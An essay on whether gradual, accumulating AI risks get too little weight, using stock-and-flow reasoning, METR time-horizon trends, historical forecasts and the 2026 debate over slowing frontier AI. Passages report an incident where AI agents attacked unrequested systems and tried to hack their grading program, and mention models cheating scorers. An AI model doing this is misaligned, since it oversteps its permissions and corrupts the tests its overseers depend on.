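# Slowly Accumulating AI Risks: Are They Under-Weighted in Forecasts and Present Decisions?

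## What makes a risk slow and accumulating

A slowly accumulating risk grows through many small additions, with no single event that marks its arrival. Sea-level rise is a familiar example. AI may produce others as people rely more on chatbots for their judgements and companies come to depend on software that nobody fully checks. Researchers disagree about whether such risks get too little weight in forecasts of harm from AI and in the decisions that governments and developers make now.

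A sudden danger and an accumulating one can have the same expected harm over ten years. An accident that would kill 55,000 people and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in that time has an expected toll of 550 deaths. A danger that kills ten people in the first year, twenty in the second, and so on up to a hundred in the tenth also kills 550. The accident is easy to picture and plan for. The accumulating danger kills only ten more people each year than the year before, so the increase in any one year doesn't look like a reason to change course.

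People can reasonably treat the accident and the build-up differently even if the expected harm is equal. The accident could happen next week, and so many deaths at once might overwhelm hospitals or bring down a government. People can learn from the build-up's death count each year, but it is certain to kill and may take years to stop. Slow risks are therefore neglected only if they get less attention than the probability, size, timing and reversibility of their harm warrant, which unequal attention alone doesn't show.

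Disaster planners use a similar distinction. The *Definition* of a disaster from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) classes drought and desertification as slow-onset because they emerge gradually, and earthquakes and chemical explosions as sudden-onset. UNDRR's *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters* describes hazards that people often ignore until they have become emergencies. This happens even though a gradual onset leaves time to prepare, which should make these hazards easier to manage. The finding concerns hazards such as drought, and applying it to AI would require further evidence.

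### Stocks, flows and thresholds

A stock is an amount present at a moment, such as the water in a bathtub. Flows are what enters or leaves it per unit of time. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, a study of how often people misjudge such systems, set out the arithmetic, which comes to this:

next stock = stock + inflow − outflow

The stock changes at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow. If the tub holds 100 units, and 10 flow in and 5 drain out each year, the stock rises by 5 a year. If the inflow then falls by 30%, to 7, the stock still rises, but by 2 a year.

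| Inflow per year | Outflow per year | Change in stock per year | Stock after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | +5 | 150 |
| 7 | 5 | +2 | 120 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 5 | −2 | 80 |

Cronin and colleagues point out, for example, that the United States' public debt can grow even as its deficit shrinks, because the debt falls only when the government runs a surplus. The same holds for greenhouse gases. At the time of their paper, humanity was emitting these gases about twice as fast as natural processes removed them, so the concentration would have kept rising even after a modest cut in emissions.

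The table keeps the outflow at 5 at every water level, but in many real cases the outflow rises as the stock grows. If 5% of the stock drains away each year, an inflow of 10 raises the level towards 200, where the outflow matches the inflow. With an inflow of 7, the level settles at 140. So a stock that accumulates will not necessarily grow without limit. Other stocks add to their own inflow, as savings do by earning interest, and their growth accelerates. For AI harms, the outflow might be the patching of flawed software or the retraining of workers, and predicting a build-up requires estimating how fast that happens as well as how much harm is added.

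Donella Meadows's textbook *Thinking in Systems* explains why stocks, or accumulated quantities, are hard to change quickly. A bather can pull the plug in a second, but the bath still takes minutes to drain. The pollutants that destroy the ozone layer took decades to build up in the stratosphere and will take decades to clear. Inertia is this tendency of a process, or of its effects, to continue after someone has cut the cause or decided to stop. Meadows also finds inertia reassuring, because soil that built up over centuries rarely erodes all at once, and the lag gives people time to experiment and to drop policies that are not working. Inertia is a reason for early action mainly where people would otherwise wait for visible damage before acting.

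*Appendix 1 Glossary* (Abrams, Lenton and colleagues, 2023), part of a report on tipping points in nature and society, defines a threshold as the level at which an effect begins. For example, a bathtub can fill steadily for an hour before water spills onto the floor. Some thresholds are also tipping points, beyond which the change keeps itself going. The glossary defines irreversibility more broadly than everyday usage does. It includes changes that persist when conditions return to what they were when the change began, and changes that take much longer to undo than they took to happen. By that definition, a harm that took five years to cause may be irreversible even if people could repair it in fifty.

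A slowly accumulating risk can still end in sudden harm once it crosses a threshold. According to one hypothesis about AI catastrophe, many small disruptions could weaken a society until an ordinary shock breaks it. The collapse would be sudden, but the risk of it would have been growing since the disruptions began.

### Four things that people call slow

People mean different things when they call a danger slow, and the remedy depends on which they mean. One meaning is that a stock is growing, and a stock shrinks only when its inflow falls below its outflow.

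A small risk that recurs every year differs from an accumulating one because nothing builds up in the world. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance of avoiding it for fifty years is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, so the chance of at least one disaster in that time is about 39.5%. But after 49 years without a disaster, the chance in the fiftieth is still 1%, and removing the hazard would immediately remove all the remaining risk.

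A risk can also be slow because its harm comes long after its cause. A worker who breathes asbestos fibres for one summer may develop cancer decades later, even without further exposure. Counting the harm gives almost no warning in such cases, because the count stays near zero until it is too late to help the people who were exposed.

Exponential growth from a low start looks slow at first. A quantity that begins at 1 and doubles every year reaches 128 after seven years and 1,024 after ten, so about half of the total increase comes in the final year. Cronin and colleagues note that when the net inflow to a stock grows exponentially, the stock does too, so anyone who assumes that a stock must follow the same pattern as its inflow is right by accident. The assumption fails under any other pattern of growth. For example, an inflow can level off, or even fall, while the stock keeps rising.

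These meanings are easy to confuse in discussions of AI. A steep rise in capability is evidence of exponential growth in what models can do, but it does not show that harm is accumulating. The damage from each new model might not last, or people might repair it as fast as it occurs.

### State risk and transition risk

Writers on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term potential, make a related distinction between state risks and transition risks, also called step risks. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits the distinction to philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in some condition, and the total risk grows with the time spent there. For example, the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely it is that a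 large one will hit. A transition risk comes from going through a change, and its size does not generally depend on how long the change takes. A state risk is therefore a standing reason to hurry, while a transition risk creates no such presumption and may be a reason to go slowly.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) applies this to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. McAleese treats its creation as a transition risk and guesses that the risk would have been about 50% if someone had built one in 2022. Each further year of safety research might lower that by about one percentage point. Natural state risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, total about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year. On those figures, a year's delay removes ten thousand times as much risk as it adds. The gap is much smaller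 when engineered pathogens and other new technologies are included, and McAleese calls the estimates for AI very uncertain.

The same technology can pose both kinds of risk. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but their continued existence is a state risk, and McAleese lists nuclear war as one. AI could follow the same course. The EA Forum calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, which fits the creation of a first superintelligence. It fits less well with harms from hundreds of millions of people using ordinary models every day, because those harms would grow with time and use and involve no transition.

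A slowly accumulating risk also differs from a simple state risk because its yearly chance of disaster may rise. Suppose the chance is 1% in the first year and rises by one percentage point each year as some dangerous stock builds up. The chance of at least one disaster over ten years is then about 43%. A forecaster who assumed that the yearly chance would stay at 1% would put the ten-year figure at under 10%, which is too low by a factor of more than four.

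### Gradual, but fast by the calendar

In this subject, "slow" has to mean gradual and without a marked event, however many years the change takes, because AI progress is not slow in the ordinary sense. Disaster planners use the word in the same way. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction lists epidemic disease among slow-onset disasters, although cases can double within days. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Annex VII Glossary* calls a change abrupt when it is substantially faster than the typical rate of earlier changes in the same system. By that definition, a period of unusually fast AI progress would be abrupt even if each model were only slightly better than the one before.

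Arguments about such progress often refer to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, sets no fixed size or computing power for the frontier, so an unchanged model can stop counting as a frontier model once others surpass it. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), capability benchmarks measure what a model can do where someone can verify the answer, as with a mathematical proof or an exam question.

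A capability harm is harm made possible by what AI systems can do, such as finding flaws in software or replacing human judgement. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes models that succeed at something people do not want from models that fail at a wanted task. As models improve, failures such as a chatbot inventing a legal precedent may become rarer, but the scope for capability harm grows.

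How quickly a risk develops affects how to respond to it. The World Internet Conference recommends rapid containment for harms that spread quickly, and sustained monitoring with early adjustment for those that accumulate and leave more time to intervene. It also recommends testing models before they are used when the dangers are widespread and hard to reverse. This advice is sensible but incomplete, because a harm can both accumulate and be hard to reverse, and in a fast-moving field even a gradual build-up may not leave much time to intervene.

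### Under-forecasting, under-weighting and under-measurement

If people do give too little weight to the build-up that kills 550, they could have made any of three mistakes, and better forecasting would help with only the first. They may have predicted 200 deaths when the evidence pointed to 550. They may have predicted 550 but, without a good reason, spent a tenth of what they would spend on an accident with the same expected toll. Or their records may include only incidents that kill more than fifty people in a day, and so leave out the build-up.

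Under-forecasting means giving an outcome a lower probability, or a later date, than the evidence available at the time supported. A possible AI example is researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. McAleese reports that Cotra moved the median date from 2050 to 2040. The 2050 date was an under-forecast only if what Cotra could have known when setting it supported an earlier date. If new evidence prompted the change, the original forecast may not have been a mistake.

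Under-weighting a risk means giving it less influence on a decision than its probability, size, timing and reversibility warrant. Chin divides loss of control over AI into a sudden and a gradual kind. Frontier developers typically base their tests on the sudden kind, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. They do not typically base tests on the gradual kind, although Chin counts it among the threats that people increasingly regard as credible. A developer who shared that view but ignored gradual loss of control when deciding whether to release a model might be under-weighting it. The developer might answer that sudden loss of control is more likely or is irreversible, and Chin's classification does not include the probabilities needed to settle the disagreement.

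Frogs get out of slowly heating water if they can, so the story that they sit still until it boils is false. Even if it were true, it would prove nothing about how people respond to slow risks.

Under-measurement means leaving a risk out of an assessment because the method cannot detect it. Most benchmarks score one reply at a time. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is kind, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who checked it alone would pass it. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them, and the user finds it harder to consider other readings of the quarrel. The case is hypothetical, but *Position* (2026), an argument for building language models around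 users' well-being, cites families who describe weeks of mounting reliance and lost sleep, sometimes ending in an emergency. They rarely describe a single catastrophic reply.

Longer tests would catch more of this, but they would not settle what caused it. Li and colleagues observe that if a user grows lonelier while talking to an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the loneliness, the user may have turned to it because they were lonely, or both. Repeated use can also do good, and they cite studies in which people felt less lonely for a while after using an AI companion.

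## The argument from a long-run trend to acting now

People who want governments and AI developers to act now often start from a graph that has risen steadily for years. Getting from the graph to a reason for acting today takes six steps:

1. A quantity has grown regularly in the past.
2. It will keep growing until it reaches some level.
3. At that level, serious harm becomes likely.
4. People cannot quickly undo the harm, or the safeguards against it have a long lead time, which is the time between deciding on a safeguard and having it work.
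5. So the latest safe date to start on safeguards is the date when the quantity reaches the dangerous level, minus the lead time.
6. That date is near or already past.

How urgently a trend calls for action depends on how long the remedy takes as well as how fast the trend is moving. Suppose the water behind a dam is rising steadily and will spill over in ten years. If the operator can open a gate in an afternoon, they can wait almost ten years. If the only remedy is a spillway that takes nine years to build, work must begin within a year. If the spillway takes twelve years, work should have begun two years ago.

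Premise 4 therefore turns a forecast into a deadline for acting, but it can't do so alone. A long lead time is no reason to hurry if the trend will level off at a safe level, or if it would do little harm even if it continued.

In premise 4, a long lead time means people must start earlier, while irreversibility makes starting late more harmful. People can still wait until just before the danger level if the safeguard works on the day it is adopted, even when the harm is irreversible. If the harm is reversible but the safeguard takes two years, waiting for the danger level means two years of harm, which may be worth accepting to avoid acting on a mistaken forecast. The argument is strongest when the harm is permanent and the safeguard is slow. Inertia strengthens it further, because if the water would keep rising for three years after the operator diverted the river, those three years count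 towards the lead time.

### Calculating the latest safe date

Many arguments about AI use a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes with a stated success rate. The best-known figures, mostly for software tasks, are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, and Blockchain News reports that model's horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate.

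Suppose that serious harm becomes likely once models can complete tasks of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, and that safeguards take 24 months. The calculation is then:

months until the danger level = months per doubling × log₂(danger level ÷ current level)

slack = months until the danger level − lead time

Going from 3.1 to the danger level of 167 is about a 54-fold increase, or about 5.75 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, models reach the danger level in 40 months, and work on safeguards must begin within 16 months. If each takes four months, models reach it in 23 months, and the work should have begun a month ago.

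The danger level and the lead time are both assumptions. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* also uses 167 hours, but as a milestone of progress, comparing a task of that length to the first project a newly hired engineer might do. A model that could finish that project would be useful, but reaching 167 hours would not by itself make it dangerous.

METR's newer figures imply less time to act. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days over the long run but only 89 days since 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 129 days since 2023, based on METR's data as of October. METR's latest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in a news article on that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, that the best models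 can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A work week is about 40 hours, only two doublings short of 167. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would reach the danger level in mid-2027, and a 24-month safeguard would already be about 17 months late. But METR's headline figures normally use a 50% success rate, so the 40 hours should not directly replace the 3.1 hours. Metavert puts the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more when the 80% horizon was three to four hours, making it about five times as long. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. If the gap has stayed the same, the 80% horizon is now about eight hours, and the safeguard is eight months late.

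Companies' records of their own work suggest a far lower starting point. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizon would have to double almost ten times to get from 12 minutes to 167 hours.

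| Starting horizon | Slack if doubling takes 7 months | 4 months | 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours (80% success, May 2026) | +16 months | −1 | −3 |
| 40 hours (work week, November 2026) | −10 | −16 | −17 |
| 8 hours (estimated 80% success, November 2026) | +7 | −6 | −8 |
| 12 minutes (80% success, work inside OpenAI) | +44 | +15 | +11 |

The last row may even understate the slack, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Which row applies depends on the harm. Someone using AI to break into computers can make a thousand attempts and see immediately whether one has worked, so benchmark performance may be a fair guide to the danger. A company that gives a model a month of research needs it to handle vague goals and missing information. For harms that depend on such work, records from inside companies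 are better evidence.

Fast growth makes the exact danger level matter less than the lead time. Raising the danger level from 167 to 334 hours adds one doubling, which takes seven months at the old pace and less than four at the latest. Raising the lead time from two years to four means starting 24 months earlier at any pace. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that systematic errors in estimates of how long tasks take people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the latest pace, that moves the date when the danger level is reached by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

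Errors in measuring a single model can be larger. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans about three and a half doublings, or about two years at seven months per doubling. Anyone who starts from one model's score could therefore misjudge the deadline by as much as the assumed lead time.

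METR judges the danger of a new model by what the model could do, not by a number of hours. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) considered whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that it probably could not. METR has also used extrapolation to show that there was still time. In a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended capability trends to judge the risks from further development over the next six months, assuming that the trends did not break. Its earlier assessment of GPT-5 found that incremental progress was very unlikely to produce models that could automate AI research or replicate themselves beyond human control. People can thus use extrapolation to argue for urgency or against it.

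### How earlier warnings turned out

Warnings based on trends have a long history outside AI, and those that failed did so for different reasons. In 1980, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years. Ehrlich had been warning that a growing population would exhaust its resources. The population grew by more than 800 million, but the prices of all five metals fell after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

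Growth came as forecast, but it didn't bring the predicted scarcity. High prices encourage miners to look for new deposits and manufacturers to find substitutes, as when telephone companies replaced copper wire with optical fibre. These responses take years, but they can start after prices rise. Still, the bet was a weak test of the argument. When the economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski re-ran it in 2010 for the ten-year periods since 1900, they found that Ehrlich would have won most of them.

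The warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, had a much stronger fourth premise. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. They also calculated that the gases would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, so anyone who waited for clear damage before acting would have to live with it for generations.

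In the early 1980s, CFCs began to seem less harmful than scientists had thought. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%. A year later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning each spring far more than models had predicted. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and later to end it. Scientists don't expect Antarctic ozone to recover to its 1980 level until about 2066. Premise 2 turned out to be false because people acted on the argument and stopped the growth, so someone who simply counted failed forecasts would mistake this for a false alarm.

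Forecasts of carbon dioxide have been fairly accurate. In 1975, the geochemist Wallace Broecker assumed that fossil-fuel emissions would keep growing by 3% a year and forecast a concentration of 403 parts per million in 2010. The actual figure was about 390. Hausfather and colleagues later checked 17 forecasts of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched what happened, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for wrong assumptions about emissions and other influences on the climate.

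The growth continued, and the harm is very hard to undo. But much of the damage from warming increases with each addition of carbon dioxide rather than starting at one particular level, although some ice sheets and coral reefs may have their own thresholds. Premise 5 therefore gives no last safe date. Every year of emissions adds to the harm, so acting in 1990 would have been better than in 2000, and 2000 better than 2010. If AI harms accumulate in this way, a calculation based on a single danger level is the wrong way to assess them, and acting after a missed deadline is still worthwhile.

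Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an argument closer to today's warnings about AI in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He feared that cheap computing, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would let small groups cause destruction that once required a state, and he proposed giving up some lines of research. The astronomer Martin Rees made a similar case in *Our Final Century* (2003), and bet that an act of bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties by the end of 2020.

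The technology did become much cheaper, with the cost of sequencing a human genome falling from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 today. But no terrorist has used biology to kill on the scale that Rees feared. Whether an accident has done so depends on the origin of COVID-19, which scientists still dispute. Cheaper tools increase the number of people who could attempt mass murder, but an attack also requires someone with the will and ability to carry it out. Premise 3 has therefore failed so far, at least for deliberate attacks. This is limited evidence against the risk, because a disaster with a 1% chance each year has about an 82% chance of not happening in twenty years.

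In all four cases, the quantity kept growing for at least a decade after the warning. The cases differed more in whether the growth led to harm and in how quickly people could respond. This suggests that arguments about AI should spend less effort on showing that a trend will continue and more on the level at which it becomes dangerous and how long a response would take.

Four famous cases are a poor sample, though, because people can choose examples that suit their view, such as Ehrlich to dismiss warnings or CFCs to support action. People also remember dramatic failures and rescues better than warnings that faded away. Successful prevention removes the evidence that a warning was right, and some warnings, including Joy's, cannot be judged yet. To measure how often the argument works, a researcher would have to collect every trend-based warning from a fixed set of journals in a single year,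 such as 1975, and decide how to score them before looking up the outcomes.

### From longer tasks to "times more capable"

Some recent writers make the growth premise sound more threatening than the measurements justify. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that developing advanced AI in an economy that aims at endless growth will increase social, environmental and existential risks. Their remedies include capping resource use and treating AI as a shared public good. They measure AI progress by the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success, which doubles every seven months, and conclude that AI systems are becoming more than three times as capable each year. On this trend, systems would be over 1,000 times as capable within six years, and by 2030 about 5,000 times as capable as OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4.

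In METR's data, the length of tasks doubles every seven months, which does work out to about 3.3-fold growth in a year and 1,250-fold in six years. Treating this as growth in capability assumes that capability is proportional to task length, which is doubtful. In running, for example, someone who can finish a marathon can go more than eight times as far as someone who can manage only five kilometres, but few people would call the marathon runner eight times as fit.

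Capability has no agreed unit. If researchers counted doublings instead of hours, the same six years of progress would be about ten equal steps, and the graph would be a straight line. The measurements fit both descriptions equally well, and they don't show that each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

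The conversion also relies on software tasks to represent capability in general, though METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. A thousandfold longer task also does not mean a thousand times more output. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could divide the problems among themselves. A long task in METR's sense is one where each step depends on the last, such as repairing a complex program in which every fix reveals a new fault.

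The newsletter Understanding AI does the same arithmetic but words the result more carefully. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, could complete tasks that took programmers about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that took them around three hours, so the newsletter calls GPT-5's tasks 5,400 times "harder". The word describes the tasks rather than the models, and it is in quotation marks because even that description shouldn't be taken too literally.

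O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. Their case for reform does not depend on the number, so it would lose little if they replaced "a thousand times more capable" with a statement that the tasks models can complete become three times as long each year. The passage on exponential growth does not establish premise 3, because it gives no lead time and no level at which harm becomes likely. Readers may feel that it does because "a thousand times more capable" sounds dangerous.

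The long lead time for reform could support their argument better than rapid AI progress does. Moving an economy away from its reliance on growth might well take twenty years. If it did, and if such reforms were the only safeguard, the work would be overdue even if AI progress slowed sharply. A horizon that started at 3.1 hours and doubled every two years would still pass 167 hours in less than twelve years.

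O'Neill and colleagues also cite the physicist Albert Bartlett, who called people's inability to understand exponential growth humanity's greatest shortcoming. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) cites him too. If Bartlett was right, people may respond too late to continuing growth, but his claim is not evidence that the growth will continue. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane acknowledge that political and social choices also shape AI development, and that surveys and forecasts cannot establish an inevitable trajectory.

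### The case for slowing down in 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. He bases his argument on a recent acceleration rather than long-run growth. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

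Amodei's other reason is a single event, which the essay calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

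These two reasons supply the specifics for most of the six premises. The acceleration is the growth, the botnet is the danger level, and models would reach that level in 6 to 12 months. The incident supports premise 3 better than a graph could, because it is evidence that agents sometimes misbehave in the relevant way and that greater skill would make the same behaviour more harmful.

For premise 4, Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would allow work that could greatly reduce the risk. If safeguards need all the remaining time plus that year or two, the latest safe date to start was one to two years ago. Since that date has passed, Amodei proposes delaying the danger. For example, if models would reach critical levels in 12 months at the current pace and the safeguards need 30 months, progress would have to slow to two-fifths of that pace for the safeguards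 to be ready in time. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

The September essay also points to a condition missing from the six premises, that an early start helps only if there is useful work to do. Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and researchers could have learned little about such dangers from them. When a safeguard depends on studying models that do not exist yet, useful work can become possible only after the last date when it would be safe to start. Only slower AI progress can then allow enough time. This reasoning applies more to research on how models behave than to laws, trained inspectors or public institutions, which governments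 could have begun to prepare in 2023.

Amodei's earlier essays in 2026 relied more on the general trend. Semafor reported in January that Amodei expected AI, at its current rate of improvement, to be better than people at essentially everything before long. *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasts fast AI progress with slow political institutions. Amodei writes that within four years, models went from hardly being able to program to producing most of the code at the leading AI companies. The essay compares legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The comparison is about lead time, since a law that takes three years to pass must be started three years before people need it.

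The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar conclusion from METR's study of progress at Anthropic. By Mowshowitz's account, the study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that people are running out of time. That interval allows very different deadlines. A danger level 24 months away at the old pace would be about 18 months away at 1.3 times that pace and 8 months away at three times.

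Critics also ask who should act on such an argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the AI industry should regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A leader's interest in slowing the race is a reason to want evidence that outsiders can check, although it does not make any premise false. Much of the relevant evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

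## Whether AI capability trends can be extended

The argument for acting now assumes that AI capability will keep growing. People usually support this assumption with trend extrapolation, extending a measured pattern of past growth into the future. For AI, the accuracy of the extrapolation depends on what the measurements capture and whether the causes of past growth will last.

### How METR builds its trend

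METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times how quickly they can complete self-contained tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. The professionals start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

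AI models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR's staff check for runs in which a model cheated the scoring program. For each model, METR fits a curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^β)

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task as long as its horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with a horizon of five hours and a β of 0.86 succeeds on about 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 25-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

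Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which corresponds to a constant doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set to 228. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161). The new estimate covered fewer models, but METR attributes the change to the tasks. The choice of tasks alone can therefore shorten the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

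| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

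The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra now works at METR and does not take the exact number literally. The intervals widen because METR has few long tasks, and in January it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so the other lengths were estimates. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because that would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and understate recent growth.

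By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and puts the best models' time horizon at about a work week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Time horizons are also growing on tasks other than METR's own. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, doubling every two to six months. But answers in all these fields can be checked, so the results provide little evidence about work that depends on judgement.

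### Many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, overcame this by linking the tests together. If an old model and a new one have never taken the same test, a third model that has taken tests with both can connect them. The study assumes that

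score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (capability − difficulty)))

where α reflects how widely the questions on a benchmark vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best explain 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation does not use release dates, so it does not assume that models improve over time.

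The leading models nevertheless improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. This linear growth is consistent with the exponential growth in METR's time horizons because, by the study's conversion, each extra unit multiplies the time horizon by about 40. At 0.55 units a year, the time horizon would double about every four months.

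Capability has no agreed unit, as Lewis (2026) also points out in *General capability*, so a forecaster can extend either line only in the units of the original data. The forecaster needs other evidence to say what a model at 4 units could do in a hospital or a bank.

Ho and colleagues also tested how extrapolation would have performed in the past. They chose the start of September 2024 as the cutoff because it was about the worst possible time to make a forecast. Later that month, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models learn to work through a problem step by step before answering, and every model that advanced the frontier after the cutoff was a reasoning model. Even so, extending the earlier trend would have only slightly underestimated the next year's progress. The small error is encouraging, but it comes from one test covering one year.

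A line with a single bend also fits the data. Before April 2024 the leading models gained 0.35 units a year, and afterwards 0.69. A forecast that extended the slower rate would have been too low by about a third of a unit after a year, or roughly six months of progress at the newer rate.

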